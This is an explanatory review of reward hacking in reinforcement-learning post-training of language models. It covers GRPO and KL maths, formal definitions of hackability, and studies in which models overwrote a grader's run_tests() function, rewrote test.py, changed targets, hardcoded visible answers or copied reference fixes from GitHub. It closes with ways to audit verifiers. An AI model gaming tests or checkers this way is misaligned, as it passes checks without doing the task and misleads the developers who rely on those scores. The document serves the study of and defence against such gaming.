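# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning post-training, and its remedies in reward shaping and KL regularisation

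## How reinforcement learning post-training works and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. It began to affect language models when developers started using reinforcement learning on them after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In this later stage, called post-training, the model answers a prompt several times, a program or another model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more probable.

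The policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The verifier accepts or rejects each response, and its score is the proxy reward. The true objective is what the designers want, but training uses only the proxy reward.

The standard illustration of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a shaping reward, which rewards steps on the way to a goal, and explained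 that this reward had changed which behaviour was optimal.

### Kinds of reward

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, separates three forms of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy worked examples and needs no reward. Preference tuning optimises against a learned judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) optimises against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

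An exact-match check extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. A unit test runs the submitted code on chosen inputs. Both are easy to run, but they check less than the designer cares about. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) defines its maths reward as 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Read literally, that rule would reward a response that listed every integer from 0 to 999, so an answer matcher has to require a single answer before comparing. Similarly, code that fails on inputs outside the test suite can still pass.

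When no program can check an answer, as with a summary, developers can train a second network to predict which response people would prefer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues collected human choices between summaries, fitted a reward model that gives any summary a single score, and then trained the policy to maximise that score. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the same procedure with preferences from a language model. A reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, and it may give high scores to strange text unlike that data.

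A judge model is a general-purpose language model that grades each response during training according to written instructions, without a fitting step. A rubric breaks those instructions into separate criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions the drug interaction and whether it gives a dose, and the judge marks each one. Projects often combine several reward signals. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes developers adding a format or length score to a correctness check, or a speed score to unit tests, and tuning the mixture for each project.

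### One GRPO step

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They used it with learned reward models, but it works the same way with any score. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and reinforces responses that score above the prediction. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the prediction. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO therefore keeps two full sets of model weights in memory, where PPO needs three.

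A step begins with a prompt, from which the policy samples a group of K responses. The verifier gives response i a reward rᵢ. The trainer then computes an advantage for each response:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the K rewards in that group. The update makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative.

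Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number. The prompt shows three test cases, the verifier runs exactly those three, and K is 8. One response implements the function properly. Another is only a lookup table from the three inputs to their expected outputs. These two pass and the other six fail. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5, and dividing by K − 1 = 7 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.463.

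| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct program | 1 | +0.75 | +1.62 |
| The lookup table | 1 | +0.75 | +1.62 |
| Each of the six failures | 0 | −0.25 | −0.54 |

The lookup table gets exactly the same push as the real program. (Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide by K where this calculation divides by K − 1, and so get +1.73 and −0.58. The signs and proportions stay the same.)

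The advantages then enter the objective that the optimiser maximises. For a single prompt it is

J = (1/K) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢₜ }

The sums run over the K responses and over the Lᵢ tokens (words or pieces of words) in each. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so GRPO reinforces unnecessary steps in a successful answer along with the useful ones. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the response. The clip limits how much one batch can change the model. With ε at 0.2, a token's contribution to the objective stops increasing once its probability has risen by 20 percent if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20 percent if its advantage is negative.

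In practice, the clip often has no effect, because the ratio is 1 when there is only one update per batch. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, does the same by default. The last term, βDᵢₜ, penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself.

Bay and Yearick prove a result for pass-or-fail rewards, leaving out the clip and that penalty. If k of the K responses to a prompt pass, the update for that prompt equals σ = √(k(K − k))/K times the difference between two averages, namely the average direction in weight space that makes the accepted responses more probable minus the average direction that makes the rejected ones more probable. In the example, σ is 0.43. It peaks at 0.5 when half the group passes and is zero when all pass or all fail, so a unanimous group produces no update. On Big-Math, a dataset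 of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they put the proportion of unanimous groups at 44 percent for groups of eight. Hacks that pass count as accepted responses, just as correct ones do. A group in which all eight responses pass by the same trick therefore produces no update, as does a group in which all eight are correct.

### The variant without the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. They also object to the factor 1/Lᵢ, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens. A long wrong answer is then penalised less per token than a short one, so the policy drifts towards long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), sets Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r) and replaces Lᵢ with a constant. The advantages in the example become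 +0.75 and −0.25.

The first effect follows from the multiplier on a prompt's update, which is σ with the division and σ² without it. Without the division, a group with one pass in eight gets a multiplier of 0.11, or 44 percent of an evenly split group's 0.25. With it, the same group gets 0.33, or 66 percent of the evenly split group's 0.5. Whether this is a bias depends on the objective. Dr. GRPO optimises the average success rate, while GRPO, in the limit of large groups, optimises an arcsine transform of the success rate that is steeper near 0 and 1. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised success rates on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled.

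There is little evidence that the choice changes accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a comparison on grade-school maths with a one-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 on two random seeds, against 0.526 for the standard run, a gap about as large as the spread between seeds. The evidence for an effect on length seems stronger. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model both ways, responses under plain GRPO kept getting longer after the reward's growth had slowed, and wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO.

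When a group has only one accepted response, that response's advantage is 2.6 times that of an accepted response in an evenly split group with the division, and 1.75 times without it. This difference matters for reward hacking when the only accepted response is a rare exploit.

### The KL term

The frozen copy in the last term of the objective is the reference policy, usually the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

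KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Imagine a prompt with only two possible responses, an honest attempt and a hack. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after some training the policy gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. If the policy goes all the way over to the hack, the divergence is ln 10, about 2.30. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric: swapping their roles in the half-and-half case gives 0.37.

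Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so GRPO estimates the divergence from the tokens it has already sampled. If u is a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one, the token contributes D = u − ln u − 1. In the toy case, if each response is a single token, u is 1.8 for the honest attempt and 0.2 for the hack. The contributions are 0.21 and 0.81, which average to 0.51 again because the policy picks each response half the time. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and 64 responses per question.

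Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), added the KL penalty partly to keep the policy within the range of text where their learned reward model was still valid. Liu and colleagues reason that a rule-based verifier is not limited to such a range, so they set β to 0, which is now also the default in Hugging Face's trainer. Their reasoning addresses drift away from a reward model's training data, but not gaps that were in a test suite from the start.

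### What counts as a hack

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) sort responses by the verifier's verdict and by whether they are correct. Correct responses do the task and pass, hacks pass without doing the task, and failures are the responses the verifier rejects. For simplicity, they assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Real verifiers do (an answer matcher may reject 1/2 because the stored answer is 0.5), so the rejected responses usually include some correct ones.

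In the group of eight above, one of the two accepted responses is a hack. The hack rate, the fraction of all sampled responses that are hacks, is 1/8. The hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks, is 1/2. The average reward is 0.25 whether neither, one or both of the accepted responses are hacks.

Moya and colleagues cite a case from Helff and colleagues, who studied tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed the label of each example instead of inferring the rule. The verifier accepted these answers because it checked only the labels. When training adds several rewards together, a bad response can earn reward even when every check scores it correctly. Li and colleagues show a model that answered a question about remainders with the wrong number but still earned the bonus for brevity because it used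 only eight tokens.

The best-known formal definition compares whole policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the average reward that a policy earns. Suppose an early checkpoint answers correctly 50 percent of the time and hacks 5 percent of the time, and a later one does each 40 percent of the time. The proxy reward rises from 0.55 to 0.80, while the true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

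Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. So a proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable, as long as what it omits does not outweigh anything it includes.

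Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Non-trivial unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies, under a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to correct the original theorem. Language models are stochastic and their weights vary continuously, so the result for all stochastic policies seems to be the relevant one.

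A single false positive, meaning a wrong response that the verifier accepts, is enough to make a pass-or-fail verifier hackable. Suppose a prompt has a correct response, a wrong response that the verifier accepts (a hack) and a wrong response that it rejects (a failure). A policy that always hacks earns 1 and is never right. A policy that splits evenly between the correct response and the failure earns 0.5 on average and is right half the time. The verifier's reward and the true reward therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, which makes the verifier hackable. Nearly every real verifier will meet this definition, but the definition doesn't determine how much hacking a given run will produce.

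Laidlaw and colleagues use a different criterion in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy it is compared with. This criterion sensibly tests whether a run did net harm. But it would not flag a run that raised correct answers from 30 to 45 percent of responses and hacks from 1 to 30 percent, even though two in five accepted responses would then be hacks. Anyone repairing the verifier will care more about the number of hacked responses.

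None of these definitions mentions intent. The advantage formula uses only rewards, so a response that deliberately games the tests and a faulty one that passes by luck are reinforced equally. Reward hacking also occurs in systems that plainly have no intentions. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolved circuit that was supposed to generate its own oscillations instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers.

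An unintentional mistake is usually a failure rather than a hack, because the verifier rejects it and training makes it less likely. If the verifier accepts the mistake, it counts as a hack even though it was unintentional, because training will reinforce it.

Overfitting is different from reward hacking. A policy that has memorised the answers to its training problems gives correct responses that even a perfect verifier would accept, but it makes errors on new problems. Reward hacking is already present on the training problems, and a stricter check of the accepted responses will find it. Training on more varied problems helps prevent memorisation but does not fix flaws in the verifier.

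Reward hacking is hardest to identify when the instructions are unclear. A model told to make the tests pass may edit the test file. Skalse and colleagues treat interference with the scoring process, which they call reward tampering, as a special case of reward hacking, so the edit is a hack by their definition if the designers wanted working code. But the model might have done the same before any reward had favoured it, because the wording allowed it. Stating the intended task plainly and sampling again is a simple way to check. A misreading should mostly go away, while a behaviour reinforced by training is more likely to persist. If the designers haven't decided whether editing the tests is allowed, there is not yet a true objective for judging whether the edit is a hack.

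## How an exploit spreads through a training run

A hack that a model almost never produces before training may appear in most of its responses a hundred steps later. Researchers can follow this spread most easily in small open models, because they can repeat a run with one thing changed and check every response against a stricter test.

### The LeetCode environment

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Aria Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. They wanted the hack to come from training alone, so they did not prompt for it or fine-tune the model on examples of it. They also gave every correct solution full reward, so that hacking would not simply be a response to a confusing instruction.

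The grader scores a solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which holds the problem's test cases. It defines this function before running the model's code, so a response that defines its own run_tests() replaces the real one, and the grader calls the replacement. The prompt includes the function's name in one short line but doesn't mention that a response can overwrite it. Designers could easily make this mistake, for example by putting the test cases in a setup block that runs first.

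Wong's team also ran every solution against the full set of real tests. They counted a response as a hack if it passed only its own version of run_tests(). If it passed the real tests and also defined its own run_tests(), they counted it as correct with an attempted hack.

Before training, hacks and attempted hacks made up 0.09 percent of responses. Each training step used 256 responses, 16 for each of 16 problems, so one would turn up about every four steps. In every run without a countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. On evaluation problems, the trained models hacked about 79 percent of the time and gave a correct solution with an attempted hack another 14 percent of the time. The evaluation replaced the function name run_tests with one picked at random from ten alternatives, such as verify_answer, so the models had learned something more general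 than writing a function called run_tests. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0 percent of the time.

Some replacement functions returned immediately without checking anything, and some printed the results where the original would have raised an error. Others checked only the easy examples from the problem statement, or contained wrong expected values that matched the solution's wrong output. Late in some runs, the policy shifted from correct solutions with attempted hacks to hacks without correct solutions, because solving the problem earned no extra reward once its own tests guaranteed a pass.

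The team tried two other wordings in case the model had misunderstood the function's purpose. One explained that run_tests() raises an error if any test case fails, and the other warned that defining the function would overwrite the grader's version. Hacking emerged under both. The hack rate was only about 21 percent with the first wording, but the team ran each variant once, so the wording may not explain the lower rate.

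### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler environment in which the true objective takes almost no compute to evaluate. In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives two files and can rewrite both. The file solution.py holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and test.py holds the code that checks the solution.

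Suppose the numbers are 4, 7 and 9 and the target is 43. An honest response fills in 4 × 9 + 7. A hack could change the target to 20 and fill in 4 + 7 + 9, or rewrite test.py so that it always returns True. The proxy reward is 1 whenever test.py returns True. The true reward checks the expression against the original numbers and target, and the researchers used it only for measurement.

Hacking was much less common here than in the LeetCode environment. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game.

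The results were different when supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed test.py, a common way for developers to filter training data. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and about 1.2 percent of the remaining examples, fewer than 200, were hacks. Models fine-tuned on this set still hacked at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began. Several learned to hack within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had hacking rates above 96 percent in the final evaluation.

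The bad examples seem to have caused the hacking. When the researchers removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried. In a separate test, the researchers used 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. In all three small models tested, hacking started latest with the 5 percent mixture. Some models still rarely hacked after training on bad examples. Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate, for example, stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning that raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's to 96 percent, and the experiments do not explain why.

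The examples also affected which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always rewrote test.py. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

Hacking also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, the researchers showed the models up to three test cases, hid the rest, and used a judge model to look for solutions that hardcoded the visible answers. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as hardcoded rose from 4 percent before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code to 41 percent afterwards. Countdown-Code had mainly taught the fine-tuned models to override the checker, not to hardcode answers, so they had apparently learned a broader tendency to aim to pass the check rather than solve the problem.

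### Why GRPO favours a rare success

Because GRPO scores each response against its group, the value of a pass depends on how many others there are. Suppose k of K responses pass, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is k/K and the squared deviations add up to k(K − k)/K, so the advantage of a pass is

A = √( (K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk) )

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, use this formula to decide which responses deserve a costlier check. It also holds for the LeetCode rewards, where a pass earns 3.5 points and code that compiles but fails earns 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. For groups of 16, it gives:

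| Passes in the group | Advantage of each pass | Without dividing by the standard deviation | Sum over all passes (with division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 6.71 |

When a hack is the only response that passes a problem, its advantage is 3.75. If 12 of the other responses had solved the problem honestly, the hack's advantage would be 0.47, about an eighth as large. Hacks are therefore reinforced most strongly on hard problems, where the fewest honest solutions are reinforced alongside them.

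The last column helps explain why hacking accelerates. If all the passing responses in a group are hacks, their combined advantage roughly doubles as their number rises from one to eight, even though each hack's own advantage shrinks. In one unaudited LeetCode run that Li, Wang and colleagues used as a starting point, hacks had reached 24 percent of training responses by step 80.

By then, hacking also earns much more reward than an honest attempt. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the LeetCode runs with ten random seeds and 400 steps. They put the honest solve rate at about 35 percent when hacking breaks out. Ignoring the half point for code that compiles, an honest attempt earns 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 points on average, while a hack that always works earns 3. Adding easier problems to the training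 set reduced hacking, as expected from the formula, since honest attempts earn more of the reward on easier problems.

It is harder to predict when hacking will become common in a particular run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on LeetCode problems and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. Some policies hacked more often than others before training but reached that point later. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe, presumably because the first few hacks are so rare that their timing is largely random.

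Sampling more responses per problem tended to make hacking start earlier. If a hack has a 0.09 percent chance of appearing in any one response, a group of 16 responses contains at least one hack about 1.4 percent of the time, and a group of 64 about 5.6 percent. Training on easy problems first also made hacking start earlier than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are left together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with a hack.

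The researchers also built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. It uses past runs to learn how a rewarded response to one problem changes the probabilities on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight new training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11.3 percent. This accuracy suggests that a hack spreads from one problem to the next in a fairly regular way, even if its first appearance is irregular.

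### When hacks outgrow correct answers

A hack and a correct response in the same group get the same advantage, so the advantage formula doesn't explain why one would displace the other. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this displacement by modelling training as a smooth increase in the average pass-or-fail reward, with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response.

Let s_G be the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses as a group. Let s_H and s_N be the same for hacks and for rejected responses, and let q be the hacked share. The hacked share grows exactly when

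(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is called correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. For instance, a policy might learn to add checks to its code, which could improve its solutions but also make it more likely to write its own run_tests(). The term is negative when learning to do the task properly moves the policy away from the hack.

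The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the update reinforces them more as that share grows.

The two terms can produce a tipping point. In a made-up model with two weights, where s_G − s_N is (1, 0) and s_H − s_G is (−0.3, 1), the leakage is −0.3 and the squared distance is 1.09. The hacked share shrinks while it is below 0.3/1.09, or about 28 percent, and grows above that. In a real model the directions change during training, so the threshold would move.

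Simulations with a small neural network behaved similarly. When hacks initially made up 10 percent of accepted responses, correctness rose throughout. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the beginning.

Correct responses can become more common even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted responses. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the hacked share of accepted responses, correct responses make up p(1 − q) of the total. This fraction falls only when the growth in the hacked share removes more correct responses than rising acceptance adds, which Moya and colleagues write as p·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dp/dt. This is more likely late in training, when most responses already pass and the acceptance rate has little room to rise.

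To test the idea on a language model, they gave Qwen2-0.5B a task in which it had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table. The verifier checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Each prompt also included a hint with the correct last pair but an error in the earlier digits, so the model could hack the reward by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

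On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The hacked share rose from 56.2 to 97.8 percent, and all five seeds changed in the same direction. The run used only 320 sampled responses. But the researchers had taught the model the hack beforehand, and hacks already outnumbered correct answers when GRPO began. The run is good evidence that GRPO can displace correct behaviour very quickly, but it does not show how often a hack becomes established.

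### Amplified or inherited

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually makes hacking worse. Some think the base model already makes the errors that a weak verifier accepts, and that training keeps them at about the same rate. Others think training amplifies these errors until they displace correct responses.

The first view has some theoretical support, since the ideal solution of training with a KL penalty leaves the mix of accepted responses to each prompt unchanged. The best experimental evidence for it comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per exercise. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

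The extra tests rejected many programs that the original tests had rewarded, but the share they rejected barely changed during training. In the main model it rose from 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the run to 15.2 percent in the last. Weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the runs that used them finished only 0.2 points behind on new problems. Zhang also sampled from the untrained models and looked at 11 recurring errors. For 9 of them, programs that passed only the original tests contained the typical wrong output at least as often before training as after.

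Zhang checked all 2,821 of these false positives from the main model and confirmed that 48 percent contained wrong code. Many of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

GRPO could still reinforce wrong code. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that the stricter tests rejected. Those programs did not become dominant, but Zhang's models were small and the main runs lasted only 400 steps.

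The LeetCode and Countdown-Code runs support the second view, as does a controlled study. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers and introduced errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. Flipping verdicts at random, even at fairly high rates, slowed learning but left final accuracy about the same. Rejecting correct answers written in a particular format had much the same effect, but accepting wrong answers that fitted a pattern could do lasting damage.

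When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to begin its answers with that word and then stopped improving, since almost everything earned full reward. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy had started writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, which replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced correct answers.

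The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Some runs collapsed even though the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In one comparison, training collapsed with a verifier that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, but only stalled with one that accepted errors on both sides and so made strictly more mistakes.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the hacked share. Suppose a policy passes an easy prompt 80 percent of the time and a hard prompt 10 percent of the time, and that hacks make up 5 percent of the passes on the easy prompt and half of those on the hard one. Across both prompts, 10 percent of accepted responses are hacks. If training raises both pass rates to 100 percent without changing the hacked share of passes on either prompt, the combined share rises to 27.5 percent. This looks like amplification,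 although the policy has only inherited its hacks on each prompt. The effect is far too small to explain a rise from 0.09 to 79 percent of all responses, but it could matter when the reported change is modest.

### Errors shared across prompts

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proposes that the outcome depends on how many prompts accept the same wrong answer. The paper tests this on a problem small enough to compute the policy's whole distribution at every step. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters had to multiply two digits from 2 to 9 (64 prompts) and answer with one of 100 two-digit strings.

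For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right product and one chosen wrong string. The cases ranged from all 64 prompts sharing the same wrong string, such as 97, to each prompt having a different one. The false-positive rate was the same in every case because the verifier always accepted exactly one wrong string out of 99 for each prompt.

Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up about 13 percent of accepted answers, averaged over prompts. When each prompt had its own wrong string, training cut that share to 2.5 percent and accuracy reached 97 percent. When all the prompts shared the same wrong string, the share of hacks ended at 16 percent and accuracy at 84 percent.

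The reason is that all the prompts update the same weights. Let V be the pass rate, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same on every prompt and that the policy gives the wrong string equally often everywhere. On a prompt that accepts the string, its reward exceeds the mean by 1 − V. On a prompt that rejects it, its reward falls short by V. If a fraction u of prompts accept it, the average push is

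u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

The string tends to spread when the fraction of prompts that accept it exceeds the pass rate. A string accepted on 60 percent of prompts would spread while the pass rate was 50 percent and decline once the pass rate went above 60. In a real policy, prompts count for more when the model gives the wrong answer to them more often or when their updates affect each other more strongly. Li, Pandey and Chen found other effects of about the same size, so the rule is only a rough guide to the direction of change.

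A control experiment gave each prompt its own copy of the network to check that shared weights caused the dependence on u. The dependence disappeared, and the separate copies reached 96 percent accuracy even when the same wrong string was accepted for every prompt.

The results depended heavily on the learning rate. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001, the ten runs with one universal wrong string ended with hacked shares between 2 and 56 percent, and the average was not clearly different from the starting value. At 0.003, the hacked share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while wrong strings that worked on only one prompt still became rarer. At 0.01 and above, these single-prompt strings also became more common, and accuracy collapsed. With GRPO sampling eight answers per prompt, the hacked share fell by 10 percentage points when each prompt had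 its own wrong string and rose by 66 when they all shared one.

This could explain much of the conflict between the earlier studies. Overwriting run_tests() works on every LeetCode problem, so training doesn't discourage it on any prompt, whereas a correct solution works only on its own problem. A wrong MBPP program that passes three weak tests also usually fails on any other problem. Li, Pandey and Chen offer this as a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured u in those experiments.

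One environment in Deng and colleagues' study provides some indirect support. It gave the model a few example tests and rewarded any program that passed them. Among the programs that passed only the examples, ordinary mistakes were at first much more common than deliberate hardcoding, but hardcoding eventually became dominant. Copying the visible answers works on every problem, unlike a mistaken algorithm, which is specific to one.

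How much accuracy suffers depends on whether a hack replaces the correct method, not just on how many prompts it works on. Both "Certainly" and "python" worked on every prompt in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, but accuracy collapsed only with "python". A policy can write "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic.

Li, Pandey and Chen also used the multiplication task to test how these differences affect verifier repairs. They started from a model that had learned both kinds of error. Its verifier accepted one wrong string on every prompt, plus a different wrong string specific to each prompt. One patch removed the universal string, and the other removed all the prompt-specific ones. Each patch eliminated exactly 64 accepted pairs of prompt and wrong answer, so the two would have looked equal in an audit that counted errors.

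At a learning rate of 0.001, removing the universal string led to 98.7 percent accuracy, and removing the separate strings led to 90.9 percent. At 0.003, the gap grew to 38 points, with a 95 percent interval of 22 to 55. The verifier's reward stayed above 0.97 in all cases, so the reward curve did not show which patch was better.

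## Testing the reward before training begins

Developers can find many flaws in a reward before training, when the flaws take little work to fix and no model has yet learned to exploit them. They write down what the verifier checks, label a sample of the responses it accepts, give it deliberately bad answers and estimate its error rates. Then they fix the verifier and test it again.

### Writing down what the verifier checks

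The first step is to list everything the verifier checks, and then everything the designers care about that the verifier doesn't check. For a coding task, the first list might contain only "runs three assertions on the submitted function". The second might include behaviour on other inputs, running time and whether the code alters the tests.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace verifier errors to four sources: wrong reference answers, the step that extracts an answer from the response, the check itself, and any access that lets the policy change the check or its surroundings.

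When the model works as an agent on a real computer, it is easy to overlook what it can access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes the repair of 731 software tasks whose original version relied on an instruction not to edit the tests. The new verifier undoes such edits before it runs the hidden tests. The maintainers also cut off network access, because a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those 351 tasks.

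### Labelling accepted responses

The next step is to sample responses from the starting checkpoint, using the training settings, and have people or a stronger checker label the responses that the verifier accepts. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a small version of this. Before training a maths model, the team tried several existing verifiers on a small set of problems, inspected the results by hand and excluded two of the verifiers.

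The stronger check can also be wrong, as with the defective extra tests in Zhang's MBPP study. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. When the model could not see the official fix, 31 percent of its passing "exploits" turned out to be the official fix. Rajan therefore ran each patch and the official fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results.

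Even a real difference in behaviour may be harmless. Rajan applied the method to 873 solutions that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding model. Of these, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the task, but a model reviewer judged only 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong. Many of the other differences were only in details such as ordering or formatting.

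Rejected responses need labels too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected maths responses in which 38.5 percent were correct.

### Empty, malformed and generic answers

Sampling from the starting model mainly reveals errors it already makes fairly often. In the LeetCode environment, hacks and attempted hacks began at 0.09 percent of responses, so a random sample of 200 would have had about a one in six chance of containing any. Developers therefore also need to write bad answers on purpose.

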